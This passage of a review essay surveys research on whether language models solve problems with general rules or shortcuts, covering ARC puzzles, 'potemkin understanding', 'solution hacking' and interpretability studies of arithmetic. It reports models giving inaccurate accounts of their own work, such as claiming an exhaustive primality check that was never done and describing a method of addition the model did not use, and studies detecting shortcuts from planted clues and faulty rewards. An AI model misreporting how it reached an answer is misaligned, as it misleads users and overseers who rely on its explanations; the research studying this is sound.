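Beger and colleagues dispute the inference, which others drew from high ARC scores, that the models reason with humanlike abstractions. They do not call the unintended rules wrong, because a handful of examples never determines a single rule, and for a solver that receives numbers, a pattern in the numbers is as real as a pattern in the shapes. They also accept that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they received the puzzles as text, though nobody has tested this.

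Whether a rule works on the next case is a better test of it than whether a person would think of it. The published percentages imply that o3's grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule (264 of 275 items) and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one (76 of 137). The figures for Gemini are 95% and 54%. Models probably state more unintended rules on harder puzzles, so the kind of rule may not explain the whole gap. But a rule that fits every example and then fails on nearly half of the test grids is a poor rule. This agrees with Millière and Rathkopf's view that a method matters because of how many cases it covers, and it gives a reason to object to Claude's sorting rule without objecting to alien methods in general.

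In a small experiment, the team also replaced each digit in the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a symbol, so that 1 became a question mark and 3 became an @ sign. The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so this should make no difference, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. Its success therefore depended partly on the digits, though the experiment can't distinguish a habit of sorting colours by number from familiarity with puzzles in the usual format.

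With pictures, accuracy instead understates how often the models find the intended rule. Even with tools, o3 produced the correct grid for 29.2% of the items but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. Much of the models' difficulty was in reading the pictures, since they often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place.

### Ten test grids instead of three

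ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so training data may well include it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that generates new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. They checked 1,600 puzzles by hand and gave them to eight reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each puzzle had three examples and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

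Like the earlier study, this result shows that one correct grid is weak evidence that a model can apply the rule every time. But it can't confirm that the models used shortcuts, because Mondorf and colleagues did not ask them for their rules. A solver that knows the rule but gets one grid in ten wrong would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so slips and faulty rules would look much the same in these figures.

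A separate result suggests that faulty rules can cause errors, at least in a small network. The team trained a network with 18 million parameters from scratch on the examples alone. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right, apparently because the rules it had learned were only partly right. With 24 examples, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten grids in 58% of the puzzles. It had none of the general knowledge that people and large models bring to a puzzle, so it needed the extra examples to rule out other possible rules.

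The team also recorded the models' internal activity while they read the examples. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activity even when their rules were quite different. In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where this was clearest, puzzles with the same operation produced more similar activity than puzzles with different operations in 73% of comparisons. The figure for puzzles with the same ConceptARC concept was 65%, and chance would give 50%. The models therefore seem to group puzzles by something fairly abstract, though not quite by the concepts the designers had in mind. The recordings don't show whether the models use this grouping to solve the puzzles.

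### Definitions that a model cannot use

Teachers infer what students understand from a few exam answers. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this works for people but may not work for models. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two good questions will expose the mistake. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person would, it may answer those questions correctly without understanding haikus.

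Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*₀ is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that if a person's *f* agrees with *f*₀ on all of *S*, it agrees with *f*₀ everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its *f* agrees with *f*₀ on *S* but differs from it somewhere else. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

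Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined, they failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% of the time at editing them. The published failure rate for judging whether something was an example is 0.55, but guessing scores 1 on this scale, so about 27% of the answers were wrong. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

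A correct definition may be poor evidence of understanding because it is easy to memorise, so the researchers also looked at models that had defined a concept and classified several examples correctly. These models did only modestly better on further examples.

A weakness of the framework is that it treats every mistake as a misunderstanding. If *f* differs from *f*₀ on a single poem, the model counts as having potemkin understanding. But a person who knows what a haiku is may count "fire" as one syllable instead of two, and many economics students can define a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one in an exam. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' errors. Their argument is convincing for the rhymes, but it doesn't provide a human failure rate to compare with the 40%.

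They also tested whether the models were consistent. Each model produced an example (or a deliberate non-example) of a concept and then judged its own work in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. In a harder version, the models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded the answers. In this test, o3-mini contradicted itself about a third of the time.

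Such a contradiction proves that either the answer or the grading was wrong, but not which. In one case, Claude wrote a question asking how two people were related if the grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other person's mother. It answered that they were third cousins, then rejected that answer when grading it. The mistake was in the grading, because the two people share great-great-grandparents and are therefore third cousins.

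### One rule, five uses

Most of the models in that study date from 2024, and they could have read many definitions of a haiku. A rule that a solver has just inferred from a few grids is a fairer test, because the solver cannot recite it from a textbook. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, made such a test from the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. As well as solving the ordinary puzzle, a model has to use its rule in five ways:

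- Definition: write a program that carries out the rule. The program has to work on the original grids and on about 300 others.
- Classification: look at five new pairs of grids and say which ones follow the rule. All five answers have to be right.
- Constrained generation: make up a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing too much of it.
- Inversion: start from a finished grid and work out an input that would produce it.

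Five recent models solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. They passed all five of the new tasks on only 21% to 58% of the same puzzles, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points.

Part of this drop arises because a model must pass all five tasks. If a model passes each task 80% of the time and its failures are independent, it will pass all five only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time, even though it is no worse at any of the new tasks than at the ordinary puzzle. At the other extreme, if a model either has a rule and can use it in every way or doesn't have it at all, its score on all five will equal its lowest score on any single task. The table compares these two extremes with the actual results, in per cent.

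| Model | Ordinary puzzle | Lowest single task | All five, if failures were independent | All five, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 34.0 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 75.9 | 40.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 30.2 | 37.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 20.1 | 38.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 42.4 | 8.1 | 20.6 |

Every model did better than it would have if its failures had been independent, but much worse than a solver whose rules always carried over from one use to another. The headline drop can be misleading. Kimi's 25-point drop comes entirely from having to pass all five tasks at once, since it did at least as well on each task as on the ordinary puzzles. The tests did change the ranking, though, because Kimi was the weakest model on ordinary puzzles but matched Claude on the combined score and scored nearly twice as high as MiniMax.

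Beger and colleagues tested whether five kinds of task reveal more failures than five attempts at one kind. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles on which it had passed everything. One attempt at each of the five tasks exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, compared with an average of 20.2% for five attempts at a single task. The difference is statistically significant, but it depends heavily on constrained generation. Without that task, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of what the five tasks reveal on these puzzles is therefore ordinary unreliability, which repeating one task would also have revealed.

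The researchers also examined puzzles for which a model had written a correct program but given a wrong answer in another task. The program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, since a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer, but the researchers take it as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. Their counts can be used to calculate a more informative figure, the error rate on other tasks when the program was correct. Across the five models, this was 16% for the newly invented pairs and 10% for the inversions.

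Even these errors don't show that the models failed to apply a rule they had. Each task took place in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the examples and may have arrived at a different one. This is quite likely. When the ConceptARC team ran 48 items three times, each model's overall accuracy hardly changed, but its rule fell into the same class in all three runs on only about 55% of the items. A fairer test of reuse would show the model its own program and then ask it to invert or repair a grid.

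Because the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles are public, Beger and colleagues also made 50 new ones. The models solved 17% to 64% of these in the ordinary way, but passed all five tasks on only 1% to 8%. They were particularly bad at spotting wrong grids that people had made, accepting 47% to 71% of them as correct. When a model had written a correct program for a new puzzle, it still got 40% of the invented pairs and 30% of the inversions wrong, though these figures come from only 128 cases.

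The 8% score is hard to judge because there is no formal human baseline. The team kept a new puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it produced the right grid, but nobody asked a group of people to attempt all five tasks. The models also worked at low reasoning effort. Claude's combined score on the older puzzles was 38% with a thinking budget and 22% without one, so more effort would probably raise the results further. Several rules can also fit the same examples, so a model may reject a pair that the designers call valid because it has found another rule that fits the examples equally well.

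### Correct answers by invalid routes

In mathematics and science, researchers can check the derivation itself. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use the term "solution hacking" for a correct answer that a model reaches by guessing, searching or remembering at the step the problem tests. The term does not apply to an unusual method that establishes the answer, or to trying candidates if the solver covers all of them.

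One problem is to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero, which the solver should derive from the law of elasticity. The model got stuck, wrote that it would recall a "known fact", correctly stated that the shape is a parabola, and added two lines of justification. In another problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It tried thallium sulphate, which was the correct answer, and stopped when the percentage matched. It never calculated the figures for the nitrate (77%) or the carbonate (87%), so it had not ruled them out.

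To judge thousands of solutions, the team used a panel of three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. First, 21 experts with doctorates in mathematics, physics or chemistry labeled 300 of the solutions, one expert per solution. The team then refined the panel's instructions until its verdicts matched the experts' as closely as possible. The panel received each problem and solution but not the official answer, and it decided by majority vote. No model judged its own solutions, so for those the other two had to agree before a solution counted as a hack. The panel's verdicts matched the experts' on 75.4% of the 300 solutions.

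It then examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to olympiad problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions. The share of credited answers that the panel called hacks ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. The team included GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, as a weak reference, and the other ten models ranged from roughly 8% to 29%. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, and the panel called 21.0% of those answers hacks, so its answers were both correct and properly derived on 38.0% of the problems (48.1 × 0.79).

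The lowest figure is also doubtful. Gemini was on the panel, so only two judges assessed its solutions, and both had to object for a solution to count as flawed. For GPT-5.5, objections from two of three judges were enough. This makes Gemini look better by comparison than it would if the same three judges had assessed both models.

Ren and colleagues describe all their figures as lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that experts had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. But whether misses outnumber false flags also depends on how common hacks are. If a fraction *p* of solutions are hacks, the panel misses 0.39*p* and wrongly flags 0.17(1 − *p*), so misses outnumber false flags only when *p* is above about 0.30. Most of the rates for recent models are below that. However, the panel probably makes fewer false flags in ordinary use, because the 300 solutions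 were chosen to include many suspicious ones. On 603 easy textbook problems, it flagged only 2.2% of the solutions as hacks. The figures are best read as rough estimates that could be too high or too low.

The experts' own standard is debatable too. The paper's main example gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, listed the primes nearby and multiplied them until it found six that worked. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it replaces the number theory that the problem was supposed to test. But every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so finding six primes with the right product proves the answer. The search is little evidence of the model's knowledge of number theory, but a user who wants the primes has no reason to complain. In the thallium case, by contrast, the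 reasoning left open the possibility that the answer was wrong.

Hacks were much more common on hard problems. The panel found them in 28.3% of all solutions to olympiad problems, right or wrong, and in 37.4% of all solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Hacks generally became rarer in newer versions of a model. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50% in version 4.5 to 20% in version 4.7, but rose to 35% in version 4.8.

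The team also told three models to derive their answers properly, without hacks, and allowed them to say that they couldn't. The strictest instructions made the models announce a plan and mark each key step as derived or guessed. Under these instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost points had therefore come from hacks, which the models mostly couldn't replace with sound derivations. But the strict instructions also made the models give up on some problems they could have solved.

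### Answers that come before the reasoning

A panel that reads solutions can catch only the shortcuts that show in the text. The model given the elastic rope problem wrote that it was relying on memory, but another model might produce a memorized answer with a respectable derivation and no mention of memory.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, looked for signs of this in the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. They interrupted the chain of thought after each step and measured how undecided the model would be if it had to answer then. Their measure is entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where each *p* is the probability of a possible next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely.

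The researchers then planted shortcuts. They began some prompts by saying what "a Stanford professor" thought the answer was. They also trained the model on questions whose reference number matched the answer, or rewarded any answer divisible by five. A chain of thought counted as shortcut reasoning if its answer passed only because of the planted clue or faulty reward. The model was typically confident almost from the start of those chains, whereas its confidence grew gradually in the others. Given one chain of each kind from the mathematics problems, the measure identified the shortcut 78% of the time when the clue was the professor's opinion and 87% when it was the reference number. On coding problems, the figures were 64% and 77%. GPT-4o, which read only the text, could not identify the shortcuts reliably.

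These were small models with three or four billion parameters, and the researchers had planted the shortcuts. A model can also have high confidence at the start without using a shortcut. One that has learned the multiplication tables should have high confidence in its answer to 7 × 8 before it writes anything, and a chess master often sees the right move at once and spends the next ten minutes checking it. The measure is most useful on problems that are too hard to solve immediately, like the mathematics problems Zhang and colleagues chose. It is not yet known whether it works on the largest current models.

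### What a stated rule reveals

The ConceptARC results depend on whether the models' rules describe how they solved the puzzles. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched its grid, and on text puzzles it did in 92% to 98% of cases. Even when the grid was wrong, the rule usually predicted the particular mistake. Unrelated explanations made up afterwards would not match this well. But a model could still have found the grid first and then looked for a rule that fitted it. The human rules have the same weakness, since Moskvichev and colleagues asked people for a rule only after they had solved the puzzle.

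Some of the accounts that models give of their reasoning are false. In one solution that Ren and colleagues examined, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a certain number was prime. An expert found that the number equals 23² × 1867, so the model cannot have done the check it described. The automatic judge had accepted the claim. Studies of models' internal workings have also found that a model described the schoolbook method of addition when it had used a different one.

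How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A proof can be valid even if the model guessed the result before finding the argument, so a reader who checks every line doesn't need to know how the model got there. But a stated rule for a grid puzzle is meant to predict what the model will do with the next grid. Even a sensible rule can't be relied on for this if the model didn't use it, or would state a different one if asked again. The simplest test is to find a grid on which the stated rule and the intended rule give different results, and see which rule the model follows.

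## What studies of models' internal workings show

A model's stated rule may not be the rule it used, so some researchers look for the procedure inside the network. They want to know whether right answers come from one compact procedure that covers every case, like adding column by column, or from many rules that each cover a few cases. Much of this work is about addition, because researchers can list every possible question and know how different methods would handle each one.

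### How researchers look inside a network

A language model passes numbers called activations from layer to layer. To find out what information they contain, researchers can train a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, trained probes on Llama3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, while it worked on problems such as 226 − 68. The probes could predict the answer reliably only at the end of the problem, and only from the 16th layer onwards, so the later layers apparently produce it. But a probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

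To find out what the network does use, researchers change parts of it and see how its output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, such as 21 + 17, and save one component's activations. They then run it on another prompt, such as 226 − 68, and replace that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that component matters to the calculation.

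By repeating this for every component, they can trace a circuit, a minimal set of components that does the job. To check it, they replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with averages over many prompts. If *s* is the score that the model gives to the correct answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

*F* = (*s*(circuit) − *s*(nothing)) / (*s*(whole model) − *s*(nothing)),

where *s*(nothing) is the score when averages replace every component. The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations of arithmetic. This located the calculation but did not yet explain it.

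### Addition on a circle

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the whole procedure that a single-layer network they had trained used for modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, where ten plus four is two. The network's numbers wrapped round at 113, and after training on 30% of the possible sums, it could do nearly all of them.

The network placed each number *a* on a circle at the angle *θ*ₐ = 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number, and stored the cosine and sine of the angle. It then combined two numbers with an identity from school trigonometry,

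cos(*θ*ₐ + *θ*_b) = cos *θ*ₐ cos *θ*_b − sin *θ*ₐ sin *θ*_b,

and the matching one for sines. For every possible answer *c*, it calculated cos(*θ*ₐ + *θ*_b − *θ*_c), which equals 1 when *c* is right and is smaller otherwise. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one still gets 0.998, so the right answer barely stands out. With *k* = 40, the same wrong answer gets −0.61. The network added up the results for a few values of *k*, and only the right answer did well on all of them.

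The network used a few circles in place of a table of 12,769 sums, so this is a clear case of a compact procedure. But the network was tiny and did only this task. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) recounts that other researchers found some networks trained on the same task had learned a different method, nicknamed "Pizza".

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the clock method in three language models with six to eight billion parameters, using sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number by its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line. Together these form a kind of helix, and describing a position on it takes nine numbers, two for each circle and one for the line.

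In the sum 36 + 59, 36 is six-tenths of a turn around the circle that repeats every 10, and 59 is nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, they add up to 0.95 of a turn. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle that repeats every 10, they are 36 degrees apart, so a small error is much less likely to change the last digit.

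To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a wrong first number and then patched in information about the right one. Patching in all the original activations raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the nine-number helix alone and 6.13 for the first nine components from a standard statistical method. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the curve's flexibility does not explain the result.

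The helix therefore carries most, but not all, of the information GPT-J uses to add. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right, while an exact clock would make no mistakes. The helix also did worse than the standard summary on three of five other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5.

### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin and colleagues had studied two of the same models, including GPT-J, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They looked at individual neurons, the simple units inside a layer, and found that about 200 in each later layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for correct arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For example, one in Llama3-8B became active on subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and raised the model's scores for numbers in that range.

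Several loose rules can together produce an exact answer. Suppose a model is computing 226 − 68, and one neuron raises the score of every number from 150 to 180, another every number ending in 8, and a third every number from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three, although none of the neurons stores the answer. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into such types. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and say it is neither memorisation nor a robust algorithm.

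The two findings may describe the same mechanism at different scales. If a model represents numbers on a circle that repeats every 10, someone examining one neuron at a time would see neurons that respond to results ending in 8, for example. A neuron that responds to a range of values could be part of a wave with a longer period. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the helix also helps to predict the activity of individual neurons. For addition in GPT-J, the helix had 86% of the effect of the full activations (7.21 / 8.34), so a compact description captures most of the effect, and something less regular may account for the rest.

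Both studies used numbers short enough to fit in a single token. Adding column by column works for numbers of any length, but a model would need more circles, or a way to reuse the ones it has, to add 30-digit numbers. A compact method need not be general, and these experiments are better evidence of compactness than of generality.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produced individual answers. They built a substitute for parts of the model from components that are easier to interpret, then graphed how these components influenced one another.

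For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other used only the last digits, adding 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5. Later components combined the two results to get 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which was not the method it had used. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's descriptions of addition, while its own method had developed separately during training.

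Claude's method is unusual, but it isn't a shortcut. If the estimate is never off by more than four, the last digit always determines the answer. The school method also relies on memorized sums, since a pupil usually remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. Lindsey's team also found the last-digit component active in texts that never mention addition, including a list of references where the model had to calculate a journal volume's year from the year the journal began. A pocket calculator, which Krakauer and colleagues use as an example of ability without intelligence, can add only when someone enters the problem as a sum.

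### The Othello board

A model can also represent a situation compactly while using a messy method to update that representation. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and capture a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves from millions of random games, without showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

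Using probes, the researchers could tell from the network's activations which discs were on which squares. When they changed the activations to alter a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. Each square can be empty or hold a black or white disc, which gives up to 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, arrangements, so the network could not have memorised them all.

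Krakauer and colleagues treat the network as a possible example of emergence through compression, but they report a later claim that its board amounts to a large bag of heuristics. That claim is about how the network works out the board, which seems to be by using many rules that each apply to a small stretch of squares. One such rule is that a particular disc changes colour when a player has just moved on one nearby square and certain others are occupied. Li's intervention was direct evidence that the board guides the network's moves, although Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak.

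The board is a good summary of the moves so far, even if the network uses many rules to produce it. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and which moves are legal depends only on that position and whose turn it is. A programmer would write the capture rule once and have the computer apply it to every square in all eight directions. The network's design has no way to share one rule among the squares, so the network has to learn the rule again for each part of the board. Some of the extra rules therefore come from the architecture and would remain even with the best possible training.

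### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that a network could predict very accurately where planets would go next without having learned the compact idea behind their motion, Newton's law of gravity. They trained the network on simulated orbits of planets around stars. To test whether it had organised its knowledge around Newton's law, they then trained it a little further to state the force acting on a planet.

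When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted the forces the network predicted, they got a strange expression that did not resemble the inverse square law. They got a different expression when they used a different sample of solar systems. This is close to what Krakauer and colleagues call "doing more with more", because a new set of cases seemed to need a new rule.

But the original task never required the network to represent a force. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and an astronomer can predict a planet's position from its ellipse alone. For short time steps Δ*t*, an accurate forecast even contains the planet's acceleration, because

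acceleration ≈ (*x*(next) − 2*x*(now) + *x*(previous)) / Δ*t*²,

where *x* is the planet's position. So the network's predictions contained the information it needed for the new task, and what it lacked was a way to reuse it. The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee a transferable law. It doesn't show that a model trained on a wider range of physics problems would fail in the same way.

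Some of the same researchers had earlier tested networks that gave directions through New York City. The networks did well on ordinary routes but failed when they had to take simple detours, as Brodsky reports in *How smart is machine intelligence?* for IBM. A person with a correct mental map of the city could have found another route.

### A puzzle solver that fails on the easiest puzzle

The 15-puzzle shows the same problem on a smaller scale. It has 15 numbered tiles in a four-by-four frame, and the player slides them into the empty square one at a time until they are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a million solutions from a standard solving program. Each training example listed the tiles on a randomly scrambled board, then the moves, then a full stop to mark the end.

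The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 of them it made the same moves as the program. It could not have memorised the answers, because there are about ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%, so no other move came close.

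About one in three million random boards is easy enough to solve in 20 moves or fewer, so a million training examples would start from 0.33 such boards on average, and most likely none. But every training example ended at the solved board, followed by a full stop, so a solver that looked only at the current position would have learned to stop there. The model did not stop when it began with a solved board, so its choices must have depended on something besides the position, perhaps the number of moves it had already made.

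Commercial models train on far more varied material, and they seldom fail so completely on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a set of simple questions from Google. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but the average fell to 85.8% when the models had to be right every time on closely related versions of a question. Most of the remaining errors across all the models tested were in reading images. Bhatia's puzzle shows how a narrow range of training examples can make a model fail completely on an easy task, but not how often this happens in large models.

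### When training favours a shortcut

Whether a network learns a shortcut depends largely on its training examples. For instance, the question "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" takes two steps. A model can identify France and then its capital, or it can rely on the strong link between "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris". Both methods give the right answer here, but if the question is about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the first gives Rome and the second may give Pisa.

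*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes how researchers tell these methods apart. A model's activations come to represent the linking fact, in this case France, when it reasons in two steps but not when it takes the shortcut. In one study, performance fell by a factor of nearly three after the researchers removed questions that a direct association could answer. Even so, some models did carry out the full computation. A small network trained to find paths through a tree of connections worked backwards from the goal, climbing one level in each layer.

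A network often memorises its training examples first and finds the general procedure much later, a change that researchers call grokking. Memorising uses more of the network's capacity with each new fact, while a general procedure uses about the same amount however many facts it covers. Developers usually apply weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights and so penalises solutions that need many large ones. Once there are enough training examples, the general procedure needs fewer large weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it.

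In the experiments that Pan and colleagues review, the change came sooner when the training data contained many combined facts for each basic one. Ordinary text often contains too few combined facts, so researchers have had to add artificial examples to bring the change about. The amount of data needed also grew exponentially with the number of steps, though teaching short chains first reduced it considerably. These data requirements help explain why a model can reason properly about a subject that people have written about in many different ways but take shortcuts on an obscure one.

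*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) tested whether a network uses the steps it writes down. The researchers trained small networks to solve problems such as 2 × 9 − 19 in arithmetic that wraps back to 0 after 96. The networks first wrote 18 − 19 and then the answer, 96. In some training examples, the researchers replaced the intermediate number, here 18, with a random one. After training, they changed the intermediate number to see whether the final answer changed with it.

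When few training examples had been wrong, the answer followed the altered step. Once the errors passed a certain level, the network worked out the answer from the original problem instead of its written step. Networks trained on error-free data used the written step, although either method would have fitted that data perfectly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward simple rules, since finishing the calculation from the written step takes one operation and starting again takes two. A network that starts again is not using a shortcut, because it does the whole calculation and can be right when the written step is wrong. But its steps will mislead someone who reads them to find out how it got the answer.

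A preference for simple rules can also hinder reasoning. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a tiny model to say whether two numbers add up to at least 10. In 70% of the training examples, the label followed a simpler rule based on whether the first number was at least 5. That rule gives the wrong answer for 7 + 1. Averaged over this and two similar tasks, ordinary training produced an accuracy of 68.8% and a robustness score of 19.4 out of 100. Filtering out suspicious examples raised these to 74.7% and 54.6. In training data like these, the shortcut predicts the labels better than the sum does, so learning it is a sensible response to bad examples.

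### Untidy models or weak tools

Even when researchers find a compact procedure, they usually have to leave part of the model unexplained. Krakauer and colleagues quote the Anthropic team's remark that a faithful description seems to require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", and treat this as a sign that language models do more with more. But a description can also be long because its parts are poorly chosen. For example, describing the planets' motions with circles centred on the Earth takes a great many circles, even though the solar system itself is no more complicated.

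Researchers have good reason to doubt their tools. Many studies use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features that people can interpret. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that this rewriting lost a great deal. When researchers put the rewritten activations back into one layer, the model usually predicted text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Newer tools recover more. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a method that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.

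In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread much of the original evidence for tangled networks. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. They also don't show whether the model is economical, because a network could have a million neurons that are each easy to understand and still need a separate neuron for every new case.

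Interpretability tools can also find structure where there is none. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested thousands of spots without correcting for chance. If each test has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests will produce about ten false alarms. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even interventions can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Claims about circuits therefore need controls such as Kantamneni and Tegmark's shuffled numbers.

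The largest research teams have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change, and in December 2026 Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team increasingly needed its methods to understand misbehaviour by current models and to catch it as it happens. Nobody has yet fully explained a large language model. One would expect this whether models were sprawling collections of rules or were orderly in ways that the tools cannot yet capture.

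Some recent findings suggest that models contain both kinds of processing. According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's researchers reported in July 2026 that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. People seem to have a similar division, since they can explain a chess plan but not how they recognise a knight.

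Human skill would probably look just as untidy to someone examining it one cell at a time. A fair comparison for addition would therefore compare the models' helix with the school method, ignoring the neurons that carry out either one. The helix consists of four circles and a line, while the school method needs 55 facts about pairs of digits and a rule for carrying. The helix is at least as compact, but the school method can add numbers of any length, and researchers have tested the helix only on numbers below 100.

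## How much data, computation and money models use

If intelligence means doing more with less, researchers should be able to measure it by counting the resources a system uses. Some count the words in the training text, while others count energy, money or moves in a game. A system can use little of one resource but a lot of another.

### Words heard and words read

Jill Gilkerson and colleagues reported in 2017 that the American children they recorded heard about 12,000 words a day from adults. At that rate, a child hears about 57 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 11 trillion words, almost 200,000 times the child's total.

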